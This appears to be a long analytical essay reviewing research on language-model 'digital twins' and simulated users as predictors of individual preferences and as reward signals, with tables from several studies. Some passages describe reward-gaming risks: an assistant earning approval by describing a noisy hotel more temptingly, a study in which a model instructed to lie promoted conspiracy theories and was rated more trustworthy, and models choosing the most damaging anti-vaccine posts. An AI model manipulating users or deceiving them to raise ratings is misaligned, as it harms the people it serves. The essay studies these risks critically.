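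A developer can make the correction more detailed. Hullman and colleagues describe methods for learning how a model's error varies with a person's characteristics, so that car owners could get a different correction from other residents. But each correction has to be estimated from human answers. If 100 people are enough for one group, a developer who divides users into 50 equal groups may need 5,000. If Ana differs from other car owners of her age and politics, her group's correction still won't account for the difference. The developer would have to ask Ana herself, and the predictions would save work only if the model could use a few of her answers to predict the rest.

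## Does accuracy on averages carry over to individuals?

In studies of several thousand people, researchers have tested whether a model can use information about a person to predict that person's other answers. The headline results seem to conflict. In one study, simulations matched people's answers almost as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. In another, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers was about 0.2. Much of the conflict goes away when we compare each score with what a predictor could achieve without any information about the person.

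### Interviews with a thousand Americans

The favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life, family, work and opinions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as them.

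The first version of the study reported that these simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A revised version uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and includes scores for predictors that know less:

| Predictor | Survey answers it gets right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
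| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview simulation's accuracy of 69.4 per cent is 87 per cent of the 79.5 per cent that participants scored on their own retest. That 87 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75 per cent on the same scale. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the most common answer and the retest each simulation closes. Simulations using demographic facts close about a twentieth of the gap, those using the interview close half, and those using both the interview and survey answers close two-thirds.

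A model that knew only averages could not have produced such a good result. Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation matched the person it represented more often than it matched a simulation with no information about anyone. The demographic simulations failed, matching the person 61 per cent of the time and the uninformed simulation 75 per cent. The simulations that had both the interview and the survey answers passed, matching the person 73 per cent of the time and the uninformed simulation 64 per cent.

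Some of this success is in predicting people's circumstances, not their preferences. The transcript contains the answer to about one survey question in ten, and clues to the answer for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with questions about background and work, religion, class and well-being, while people's other survey answers were a better guide to their attitudes. An assistant needs to know such facts about its user, but it can't tell from them which of two replies the user would rather read.

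The interviews did not help predict people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations given the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and predicting that people would repeat their earlier choices was off by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview shows how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, simulated users may be least reliable for choices that put the real user's money or reputation at risk.

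Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it. The researchers collected the data before the company existed. They have not released the interview transcripts, for privacy reasons, so outsiders can check the simulations' scores but cannot rebuild the interview simulations to test them on new questions.

### Nineteen new studies with digital twins

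Peng, Gui and colleagues, a group centred on Columbia University, ran a larger test with public data in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to hiring algorithms and whether they would share a misleading article, and 1,784 took part. Each person's digital twin was GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt.

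They measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a seven-point scale, a miss of one point scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each question, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans'.

| What the predictor has | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
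| A model that knows nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| A model with more than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, compared with 63 per cent for random answers and 73 per cent for a model that knew nothing about the person. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. It raised the correlation more, though 0.20 is still low. Correcting simulated answers with real ones has saved little human data in practice because the method depends on this same within-question correlation.

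Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both, missing each by one point. Their digital twins predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. An assistant could use the twins to decide which person needs more reassurance, but it would still be wrong about how much each one needs.

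The twins' answers varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those of the uninformed model than to those of its own human, even though the twin had been given 500 of that person's answers. They were closer still to the answers of the model given 14 demographic facts, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of stereotyping. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income and for political moderates.

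The last two patterns concern the direction of the errors. The twins trusted other people and technology more than real people did. They accepted algorithmic hiring more readily and considered targeted advertising less intrusive. They also knew more and reasoned better than real people. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this bias strongly in a well-known experiment but not at all in a new one, probably because the training text describes the well-known experiment. A reward built from such twins would penalize a system too little for collecting personal data, for nearly every user, because the twins lean the same way.

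Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers roughly halved most of these distortions. The simulated answers' standard deviation rose from 70 per cent of the human figure to 87 per cent, and on average the answers no longer leaned towards a demographic stereotype. The excess rationality in the economic games did not shrink. Park told Stanford HAI that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so models generalise by race less often. But less stereotyping does not ensure equal accuracy across racial groups. In the revised study, the gap in accuracy between them was 1.8 points wider with interviews than with demographic facts alone.

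### The four parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues split people's answers into three parts, which helps show what the twins are missing. Suppose support for closing the town centre to cars averages 50, and Dana, a resident, rates it 70 in May and 62 in June. Dana's lasting view is about 66, which is 16 points above average. If Dana rates most proposals about 4 points higher than other people do, then 4 of those 16 points are the person signal, a general tendency to approve of things. The other 12 are the person-by-item signal, Dana's particular liking for this proposal. The 4 points by which each answer differs from 66 are noise.

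The Twin-2K-500 researchers had asked people some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions to measure how much of the variation around the item means comes from each part:

| Part of the answer | Share of variation around the item mean | How much of it the twins recover |
|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | About a third |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | About a tenth |
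| Noise | 38.8% | None, since nobody can predict it |

The first two shares add up to 61.2 per cent, so most of what makes one person's answer differ from the average is stable. The retest shows that people's answers are too consistent for fickleness to explain the twins' correlation of only 0.20. Noise would limit even a perfect predictor of people's lasting views to a correlation of about 0.78. People's own earlier answers correlate with their later ones at 0.61 and recover 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal.

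A twin's predictions do fit its own human better than they fit a stranger, but only slightly. When Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the predictions from the 19 studies between participants, the share of individual variation that the predictions explained fell from 4.4 per cent to less than 0.04 per cent.

This split also explains how two groups reached opposite conclusions about twins of the same people. Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, reported that the twins came close to people's own retest accuracy. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of retest accuracy, but predicting each item's mean for everyone reached 92.6 per cent. Peng's group instead measured the correlation across people within each question, which predicting the same answer for everyone cannot raise.

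The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined. Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100 but is calculated differently for each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Item mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210, studies held out of training | 71.4 | 73.3 |

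This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the item mean comes from other participants' real answers to the same question. The model had no access to those answers, and a developer with a new question would not have them either. A model could also do worse than the item mean because it misjudged the average, even if it predicted well how individuals differ. Subtracting the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions gives stronger evidence. In the four datasets, the predictions then explain between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of the differences between people.

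### What more information and better models changed

Richer descriptions of people help. In the new studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 per cent of individual variation with no description, 2.2 per cent with demographic facts and 4.4 per cent with the full record. That is a large relative gain, but most of the stable variation remains unexplained. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro did not help, as none explained more than 3.5 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude Opus 5.5 would do with the same records.

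Extra detail helps a simulation only if it is true of a real person. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) added invented attributes, such as education and decision style, to personas that began with only an age and a gender. As the descriptions grew, the models' internal representations of different personas became more alike, and in one model the average distance between them fell by nearly 60 per cent. In tests on marketing data, the age-and-gender personas predicted behaviour with 62 per cent accuracy, against 51 per cent for detailed customer profiles written by experts. A developer who fills out a thin user profile with plausible guesses may therefore make the simulation worse.

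Fine-tuning on human answers brought the spread of the twins' predictions closer to that of people's answers, but made the twins worse at telling people apart. In the new studies, the typical spread rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal the twins recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variation around the item means, and in Twin-2K-500 it fell from 5.7 to 0.5. The fine-tuned twins too often gave an unusual answer when the person they modelled had not.

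The models that Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned on SocSci210 had the same weakness: they became better at predicting the distribution of answers, but the improvement did not extend to individuals. One version explained 7.6 per cent of the individual variation in studies it had trained on and 0.7 per cent in new ones. Another explained 1.8 per cent in new studies, about the same as a model without the fine-tuning.

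Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They trained an open-weight model on some participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. It predicted 75.2 per cent of survey answers correctly, probably because its training included other people's answers to the same questions. Ahn and colleagues found something similar with ridge regression, a simple statistical method, which they gave the same records as the twins plus other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0 per cent of individual variation in the new studies, compared with 4.4 per cent for the twins, and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3 per cent.

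So people's records contain information that the twins fail to use, and other people's answers to the same question help extract it. A film service has such answers because thousands of customers rate the same film. A reward model usually has no other people's judgments of a reply to draw on, because the assistant in training writes a new one each time.

Opinions on public policy are an exception to these poor results. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for particular policies, the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 questions about other matters, they recovered less than a hundredth, although there was almost as much signal to recover. This is probably because the records include party and ideology, which correlate with views on many policies. Ahn and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the records lack information relevant to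 the other questions or the model fails to use it.

The exception doesn't cover politics as a whole, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than average for political outcomes. Accuracy seems to depend on how closely the record bears on the question. That would also explain much of why Park's simulations succeeded on the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion and family, and failed on the economic games. If Ana's assistant knows how she votes, it can make a fair guess at her view on closing the town centre to cars, but it probably can't infer from her vote whether she wants blunt criticism of her novel.

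### When sixty per cent want one reply and forty per cent the other

Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's users want blunt criticism of their writing and 40 per cent want encouragement. A reward model trained on all their choices, with no information about who made them, scores blunt replies higher than encouraging ones by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the penalty β for moving away from the starting model is 0.1, and that model gives each kind of reply half the time, training makes the assistant blunt 98 per cent of the time. The reward model predicts the average preference exactly, but 40 per cent of users nearly always get the reply they don't want.

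Simulating each user could in principle fix this. If the simulations also split 60 to 40, and their choices correlate with the real users' choices at r, the share of users who get the reply they want is 0.52 + 0.48r.

| How the assistant chooses a style | Users who get the one they want |
|---|---|
| At random, blunt for 60% of users | 52% |
| Blunt for everyone | 60% |
| By a simulation with a correlation of 0.20 | 62% |
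| By the user's own earlier choice, with a correlation of 0.61 | 81% |

The random assistant in the first row matches the distribution of preferences perfectly but satisfies the fewest people. Compared with ignoring individual differences, simulating every user at the twins' level of skill would satisfy two more people in a hundred, and asking each user once would satisfy 21 more. The last two rows are only a rough guide to preferences between replies, because their correlations come from survey answers.

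With a larger majority, a weak simulation becomes useless for this decision. If 70 per cent of users wanted bluntness and the simulations were as good as before, a user whose simulation chose encouragement would still have a 56 per cent chance of preferring bluntness. The best policy would be to ignore the simulation and be blunt with everyone. Better individual prediction helps the minority only once it is accurate enough to outweigh the presumption that a user agrees with the majority.

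### How reward models do with real users' criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and with a list of things that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered them and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second about 1.5.

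The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer 75.9 per cent of the time in its best subject, but it had also written the answers. In the main test, the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so the score cannot measure how well they know any individual user. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. Differences in general quality may also have contributed, since raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

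Accuracy fell when the researchers added the user's past questions. General reward models learn from pairs of prompts and answers, and the added questions seem to have interfered with their scoring. Accuracy improved when the researchers trained a separate model to turn the questions into a list of the user's likely criteria and gave the reward model that list instead. When given the user's true criteria, a reward model was almost always right.

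That last result is the most useful for developers. Reward models can apply a person's criteria when given them, but have difficulty inferring them from the person's past. Asking new users what they care about on a form might therefore help more than building a better simulator, at least for preferences people can put into words.

It is less clear how well the benchmark scores predict how a finished assistant will perform. Ma and colleagues used six of the reward models to train a small language model and ranked the results. The rank correlation with the benchmark scores was 0.37. They present this as a strength because earlier benchmarks did worse, but a correlation based on only six models is weak support for choosing a reward model by its score.

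### Profiles that pull people towards their group

Many developers personalise an assistant by giving it a short profile of the user, with details such as age, education and region. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, work and family. Seven models answered 55 of its questions, with and without each respondent's profile. For five of the seven, the profile brought the answers closer to the respondent's own. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and a respondent's rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

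The profile also pulled the model's answers towards those typical of the respondent's demographic group. For 81 per cent of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were nearer to the centre of the group than the respondent's own. The figure was about 50 per cent when respondents were compared with other real people from the same group. Larger models in the same family stereotyped more than smaller ones.

Zhong and colleagues treat this pull as a loss of individuality, but it partly results from sensible guessing. If a council knows only that a resident owns a car, and car owners' support for the closure averages 40, then 40 is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. A predictor that always guessed this way would be at the group's centre every time and would score close to 100 per cent on their measure. The pull is clearly a fault when it makes predictions worse, as it did with one smaller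 model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its correlation with respondents fell from 0.60 to 0.55 when it received their profiles, and 69 per cent of its answer sets were nearer the group's centre than the respondent's own answers were.

Replacing the profile with a conversation reduced the stereotyping in all seven models. For GPT-5.1, the share of respondents whose simulated answers were nearer the group's centre fell from 81 to 32 per cent. But its correlation with respondents' answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which is lower than when it had no information about them. The conversations were mostly synthetic and about careers or investments, so they may have contained little about people's values. On 80 real conversations, three of the four models tested also gave simulated answers further from the group's centre. An assistant can therefore treat Ana as less typical of car owners and still be wrong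 about her.

A sensible guess about a group can still do harm when used as a reward signal. An assistant trained to please simulated car owners learns to oppose the closure on behalf of all car owners, including those who support it. Those supporters then have to correct the assistant's firm initial assumption that they oppose it.

### Uses that need only averages

Ahn and colleagues point out that a study can estimate a population's average without predicting individuals. A filter for harms that nearly everyone condemns doesn't need to predict individuals either, so the twins' failures do little to weaken Barnett's argument about avoiding disasters.

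But such a filter misses harms that depend on the person. Suggesting champagne to celebrate a promotion would get a high average score, but it could do real damage to a recovering alcoholic. The assistant needs to know that the user is in recovery, which it can't learn by predicting the average reaction more accurately.

In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer also differed from the humans', by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten randomly chosen people would give about the same error. When a developer can put a question to people directly, asking ten of them is easy. Simulating averages makes more sense when there are thousands of questions, as when a reward model has to score every reply in a training run.

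A developer must also decide which questions people agree on, and simulations are a poor guide to that because their answers vary too little. Suppose people's ratings of a proposed feature follow a bell curve with an average of 70 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About 16 per cent of people would rate it below 50, meaning they are against it. A simulation with the right average but only 63 per cent of the human standard deviation, which was typical of the twins, would put that share at 6 per cent. The developer might reasonably conclude that almost nobody minds and apply one rule to everyone.

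## Do predicted choices show what people value?

Even if a simulation could predict every answer Ana gives, her answers would still depend on what she had just read, the wording of the question and how much time she had. They also wouldn't reveal her reasons, and an assistant that got those reasons wrong could choose badly for her in a new situation.

### Predicting what moves people

Many of the experiments in the *Nature* study measure influence. A model that forecasts their results well can predict how much a message will influence people, but not whether that influence leaves them better off. In the earlier example, reading about shop takings raised support for closing the town centre by 10 points. The treatment effect would be 10 points whether the message gave worried residents a good reason to stop worrying about the shops or misled residents because the towns it described were unusual.

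Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine, a harmful use of this skill. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such a post but still help somebody choose the most damaging one from an existing set. The same predictions would help a health agency decide which posts to rebut. They are equally useful for both purposes because they include no judgement about which change in people's intentions would be good.

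This is a problem for a reward based on predicted approval, because an assistant can raise a person's approval by serving them better or by changing what they approve of. Suppose a user would rate a holiday plan 70 out of 100. The rating would rise to 80 if the assistant found a quieter hotel, and to 85 if it kept the noisy hotel but described it more temptingly. If the reward used accurate predictions of these ratings, it would favour the tempting description. If it used a cruder simulation that ignored wording, the noisy hotel would score 70 however it was described, and the reward would favour the quieter hotel. In this example, predicting more accurately how people respond to wording makes the reward worse.

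People sometimes give higher ratings to an AI that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could shift average belief substantially in either direction. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard arguments against it, and reported more trust in AI. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would have given the misleading conversations higher scores.

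The experiment doesn't imply that training on ratings would produce an AI that promotes conspiracy theories, since the researchers instructed the model to promote them. They also found that telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive, and that later corrections reversed the change in participants' beliefs. But those remedies came from a rule about accuracy, which nobody would have derived from the participants' approval.

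A developer might try to remove the incentive by scoring each action according to what the user would have said before the conversation. The assistant would then gain nothing by talking up the noisy hotel. But if the user had liked the hotel before learning that it was next to a nightclub, the assistant would also gain nothing by telling them. To reward the explanation and not the sales pitch, the developer needs a standard for which influences are legitimate, and a forecast of people's answers doesn't provide one.

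### Tying a value to a surface feature

Even when nobody is trying to influence a choice, several reasons could explain it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, all of these doctors work in family medicine. If an assistant concludes that the patient wants a family doctor, rather than any doctor who explains things well, it will recommend family doctors even if they are brusque, and steer the patient away from a specialist who would have suited them better.

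The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences and then breaks them. Each test pairs two values with two surface features. The values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, such as justice and not harming others, and from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which includes tradition and universalism. The surface features are matters of taste in how an AI behaves, such as whether it addresses people formally or informally. Volunteers could reliably tell the values from the surface features.

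In one case, a user chooses between two AI tools for analysing legal contracts. One tool adapts to how people use it and tries to avoid harming anyone, but may leave its past errors uncorrected. The other uses fixed methods and corrects its past errors. The user picks the adaptive, harm-avoiding tool, and makes the same kind of choice in every other example given to the model. The user might care about avoiding harm or might just like tools that adapt.

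The test question then swaps the features, so that the harm-avoiding tool uses fixed methods and the error-correcting tool adapts. The model has to predict which one the user will choose. Its answer shows whether it followed the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (adaptive methods).

Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 such combinations, 50 in each of eight settings, including healthcare, finance and education. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices and asked ten test questions each time, for a total of 12,000 questions per model. Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers and followed the value in 30 per cent of them. Random guessing would have followed it 50 per cent of the time, and every model scored below that.

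The researchers also tried asking the models to reason step by step before answering, and telling them explicitly to go by the user's deeper value:

| Answers that followed the value | Told to follow the value | Standard question | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44% | 40% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38% | 35% | 21% |
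| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 37% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27% | 23% | 21% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. In three of the five same-family comparisons, the smaller model followed the value more often, though the differences averaged only 0.07. Reasoning made the results worse, apparently because the surface features kept appearing in the models' written reasoning. The results depended more on which value was tested than on the setting. The models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism 42 per cent, and did worst with keeping faith and self-improvement.

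All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about the models developers would use as simulated raters today.

### When the evidence fits both explanations

The models weren't obviously wrong to follow the surface feature, because the user's choices fit that feature and the value equally well. If a model initially gives the value explanation a 30 per cent probability, 40 more choices that fit both explanations should leave that probability unchanged. The observed rate barely changed, from 31 per cent with the fewest examples to 30 per cent with the most. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation a model defaults to when the evidence supports both equally, and most of these models assumed that people choose by style.

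Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how real users choose, and the researchers didn't collect evidence on that. In one check, people who had been told which value the user held predicted the choice that fitted it 91 per cent of the time. But none of the three human studies had people work out the value from the user's choices, as the models had to. If they had, people might also have followed the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rates.

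The models' results under explicit instruction are stronger evidence of a fault, because the rate rose only to 33 per cent even when the models were told to go by the deeper value. They did well when the researchers stated which values the options embodied, so they seem able to apply a value but poor at inferring one from a series of choices. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in reward models.

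Unlike a forecaster, an assistant also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the user just likes adaptive tools and a 30 per cent chance that they care about avoiding harm. A forecaster should predict that the user will pick the adaptive tool. But suppose that giving the adaptive tool to a user who cares about harm causes a loss of 10, while giving the fixed, less harmful tool to a user who likes adaptive ones causes a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3, for the adaptive tool and 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, for the fixed one. The assistant should therefore supply the fixed tool, or ask, even though the adaptive tool is the better prediction of what the user would pick.

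### The same choice with different weights

Newer models can also match the direction of people's choices without matching what drives them. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They varied the context, such as whether the shopper was buying a treat or replacing something, and whether the shopper was browsing a curated page or a list sorted by price. Contexts that suggest pleasure make people buy the premium version more often, and they had the same effect on every model. On average, these contexts made the models more than twice as likely to choose it.

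According to the theory of human choice that the researchers used, this happens because a pleasurable context makes people care more about quality and less about price. They tested for both shifts in ten of the models by varying prices and product descriptions. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and context showed both expected shifts, and 12 per cent showed the opposite of both.

A wrong account of the weights can go unnoticed until the options change. Suppose Ana is choosing between a plain jam and a fancy one that is 4 points better and costs $3 more. In a convenience store, she gives each point of quality a weight of 0.5 and each dollar a weight of 1, so the fancy jam scores 2 − 3 = −1 and she leaves it. In a farm shop, her weight on quality rises to 1, so the fancy jam scores 4 − 3 = +1 and she buys it. A second account keeps the weight on quality at 0.5 but adds 2 to the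 score of anything fancy in a farm shop, and it predicts the same two choices. If the farm shop then stocks a fancy jam that is 8 points better than the plain one and costs $7 more, the true weights give 8 − 7 = +1, so Ana would buy it. The second account gives 4 + 2 − 7 = −1, so an assistant relying on it would leave out a jam she wants.

Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and earlier findings about people, not with shoppers making the same choices, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the theory. The models also chose for themselves instead of predicting a customer's choices. Still, the results are a reason not to infer what someone cares about from a simulation that picks the right product.

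### How rational do models expect people to be?

To infer what people want from what they do, a model needs some estimate of how well they pursue it. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined this using a large collection of human choices between gambles. A classic rule is to take the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so by this rule it is better than a guaranteed $40, though many people would take the $40.

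When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the expected-value rule but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Those choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule. When the researchers asked the model to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

They then reversed the task and had models infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes one sweet and leaves a pair of others, for example, probably likes the one they took very much. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices by how strong a preference each revealed, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to interpret others' choices as rational, even though their own often aren't. Human reviewers asked to check the model's inferences would therefore probably agree with them, even when those inferences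 were wrong.

Assuming people are more rational than they are can badly distort inferences about what they want. Suppose Ben pays $60 to insure a $1,000 phone against a 2 per cent chance of loss. An assistant that assumes he maximises expected value must conclude that losing the phone would cost him at least $3,000, since 2 per cent of $3,000 is $60. It might then spend heavily to protect a phone he isn't especially attached to. But Ben may just dislike risk or overestimate small chances. The same assumption would imply that Maria the smoker is better off with the cigarettes she buys, because someone who always acts in her own interest wouldn't buy them otherwise.

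Later tests of other models had mostly similar results. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study of guessing games in which players choose a number from 0 to 100. In the usual version, the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected others to do the same, they would all choose 0. Real players choose much higher numbers, so a player who expects perfect reasoning guesses too low. The models often lost by guessing too low, even against first-year undergraduates. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

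Newer models also maximise expected value more consistently in their own choices. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and measured the guaranteed amount they would accept instead. That amount rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to about 9.5 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious and more influenced by what the choice was about. These results concern models' own choices rather than their predictions about people, but Liu and colleagues found that models chose gambles as simulated participants in nearly the same way as they predicted people would. If that is still true, a more rational model may be worse at judging what an ordinary person's choices reveal.

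Models don't always overestimate people's rationality, which makes this error harder to correct. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants forecast a changing quantity and decided how much weight to give the latest surprise. In a stable setting, where the right weight was 0, simulated participants based on GPT-4 were more rational than people, giving it 0.16 compared with people's 0.59. In an unstable setting, where the right weight was 0.94, they were much less rational, giving it 0.33 compared with people's 0.89. GPT-4 reacted less than people did in both settings, so it looked more rational only where people overreacted. Bini and colleagues (2026), in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found that more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like humans but often answered questions about beliefs rationally.

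Models can also infer a preference where a choice reveals none. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. They added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone who wants more money would. Both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. An assistant making the same mistake could see a customer take the larger of two packets and conclude that the customer likes the brand.

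### Momentary, stated and reflective preferences

A person can have several preferences about the same thing. When Ben starts another episode of a series at midnight, he is acting on a momentary preference. In a survey, he states a preference for getting eight hours' sleep. After keeping a diary for a month, he might conclude that he is fine on seven hours and that the late episodes are the only time he and his wife spend together. A preference based on those conclusions would be a reflective preference, one he holds after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.

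These preferences conflict, and the stated one isn't always closer to the reflective one. A streaming company that trained its assistant on viewing records would keep Ben up. If it used survey answers instead, the assistant would nag him to go to bed, which might lead him to give up something he values more than sleep.

Survey experiments record what people say, often minutes after they have read a message. Field experiments mostly record what people do at the time. Language models have therefore shown skill at forecasting stated and momentary preferences, but researchers seldom measure reflective preferences, which take much longer to collect. A developer could test whether a model can forecast these by having it predict what participants will say after a weekend of reading and discussion, then comparing the predictions with their answers. Accurate predictions would be better evidence about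 values than anything in the *Nature* study. The results would still depend on who chose the reading and led the discussion, so the developer would again have to decide which influences to allow.

Ashkinaze and colleagues base their idea of a deep value on a related distinction by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another episode, and second-order desires about which desires to have. Ben may want to keep watching and also wish that he didn't want to. A record of what he watched reflects only the first desire, and so does an accurate forecast of that record.

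### Forecasting what people will come to value

What people want on reflection may also change over decades. An AI trained on today's answers could hold people to views that they or their children would reject. Value forecasting is a proposal to address this by predicting where people's values are heading, in particular where they would settle if people had more money and better information. Developers would then use the forecasts to help set an AI's goals. The proposal is appealing partly because people can check forecasts, unlike a philosopher's account of what perfectly informed people would want.

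One test used the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. Given answers to 16 of its questions up to 2010, language models predicted the 2024 answers with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a simple baseline. They predicted the direction of change correctly 94 per cent of the time. But their training data included text written after 2010, so they may already have known about much of the change.

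The share of Americans who accept same-sex relations rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey, predicted that the share would rise further to 69 per cent that year, but it fell to 55. GPT-4o was off by 14 points, while a forecast of no change since 2021 would have been off by 7. The fall may be temporary, as 2024 was a polarised election year and the survey had changed how it collected answers. One question in one year isn't enough to show that models are bad at forecasting values, but a developer who had set an AI's goals by GPT-4o's forecast would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

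Even if GPT-4o had correctly predicted the fall in acceptance, it wouldn't follow that an AI should act on the predicted views. Few people who support same-sex couples would have taken the forecast as a reason to treat them worse. Forecasts of values can't guide anyone without some further argument, and the proposal itself treats them only as information for democratic debate. Such forecasts could also be self-fulfilling, because an assistant that talks to millions of people every day and acts on the values it expects them to adopt may help bring those values about.

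### What a choice between two options leaves out

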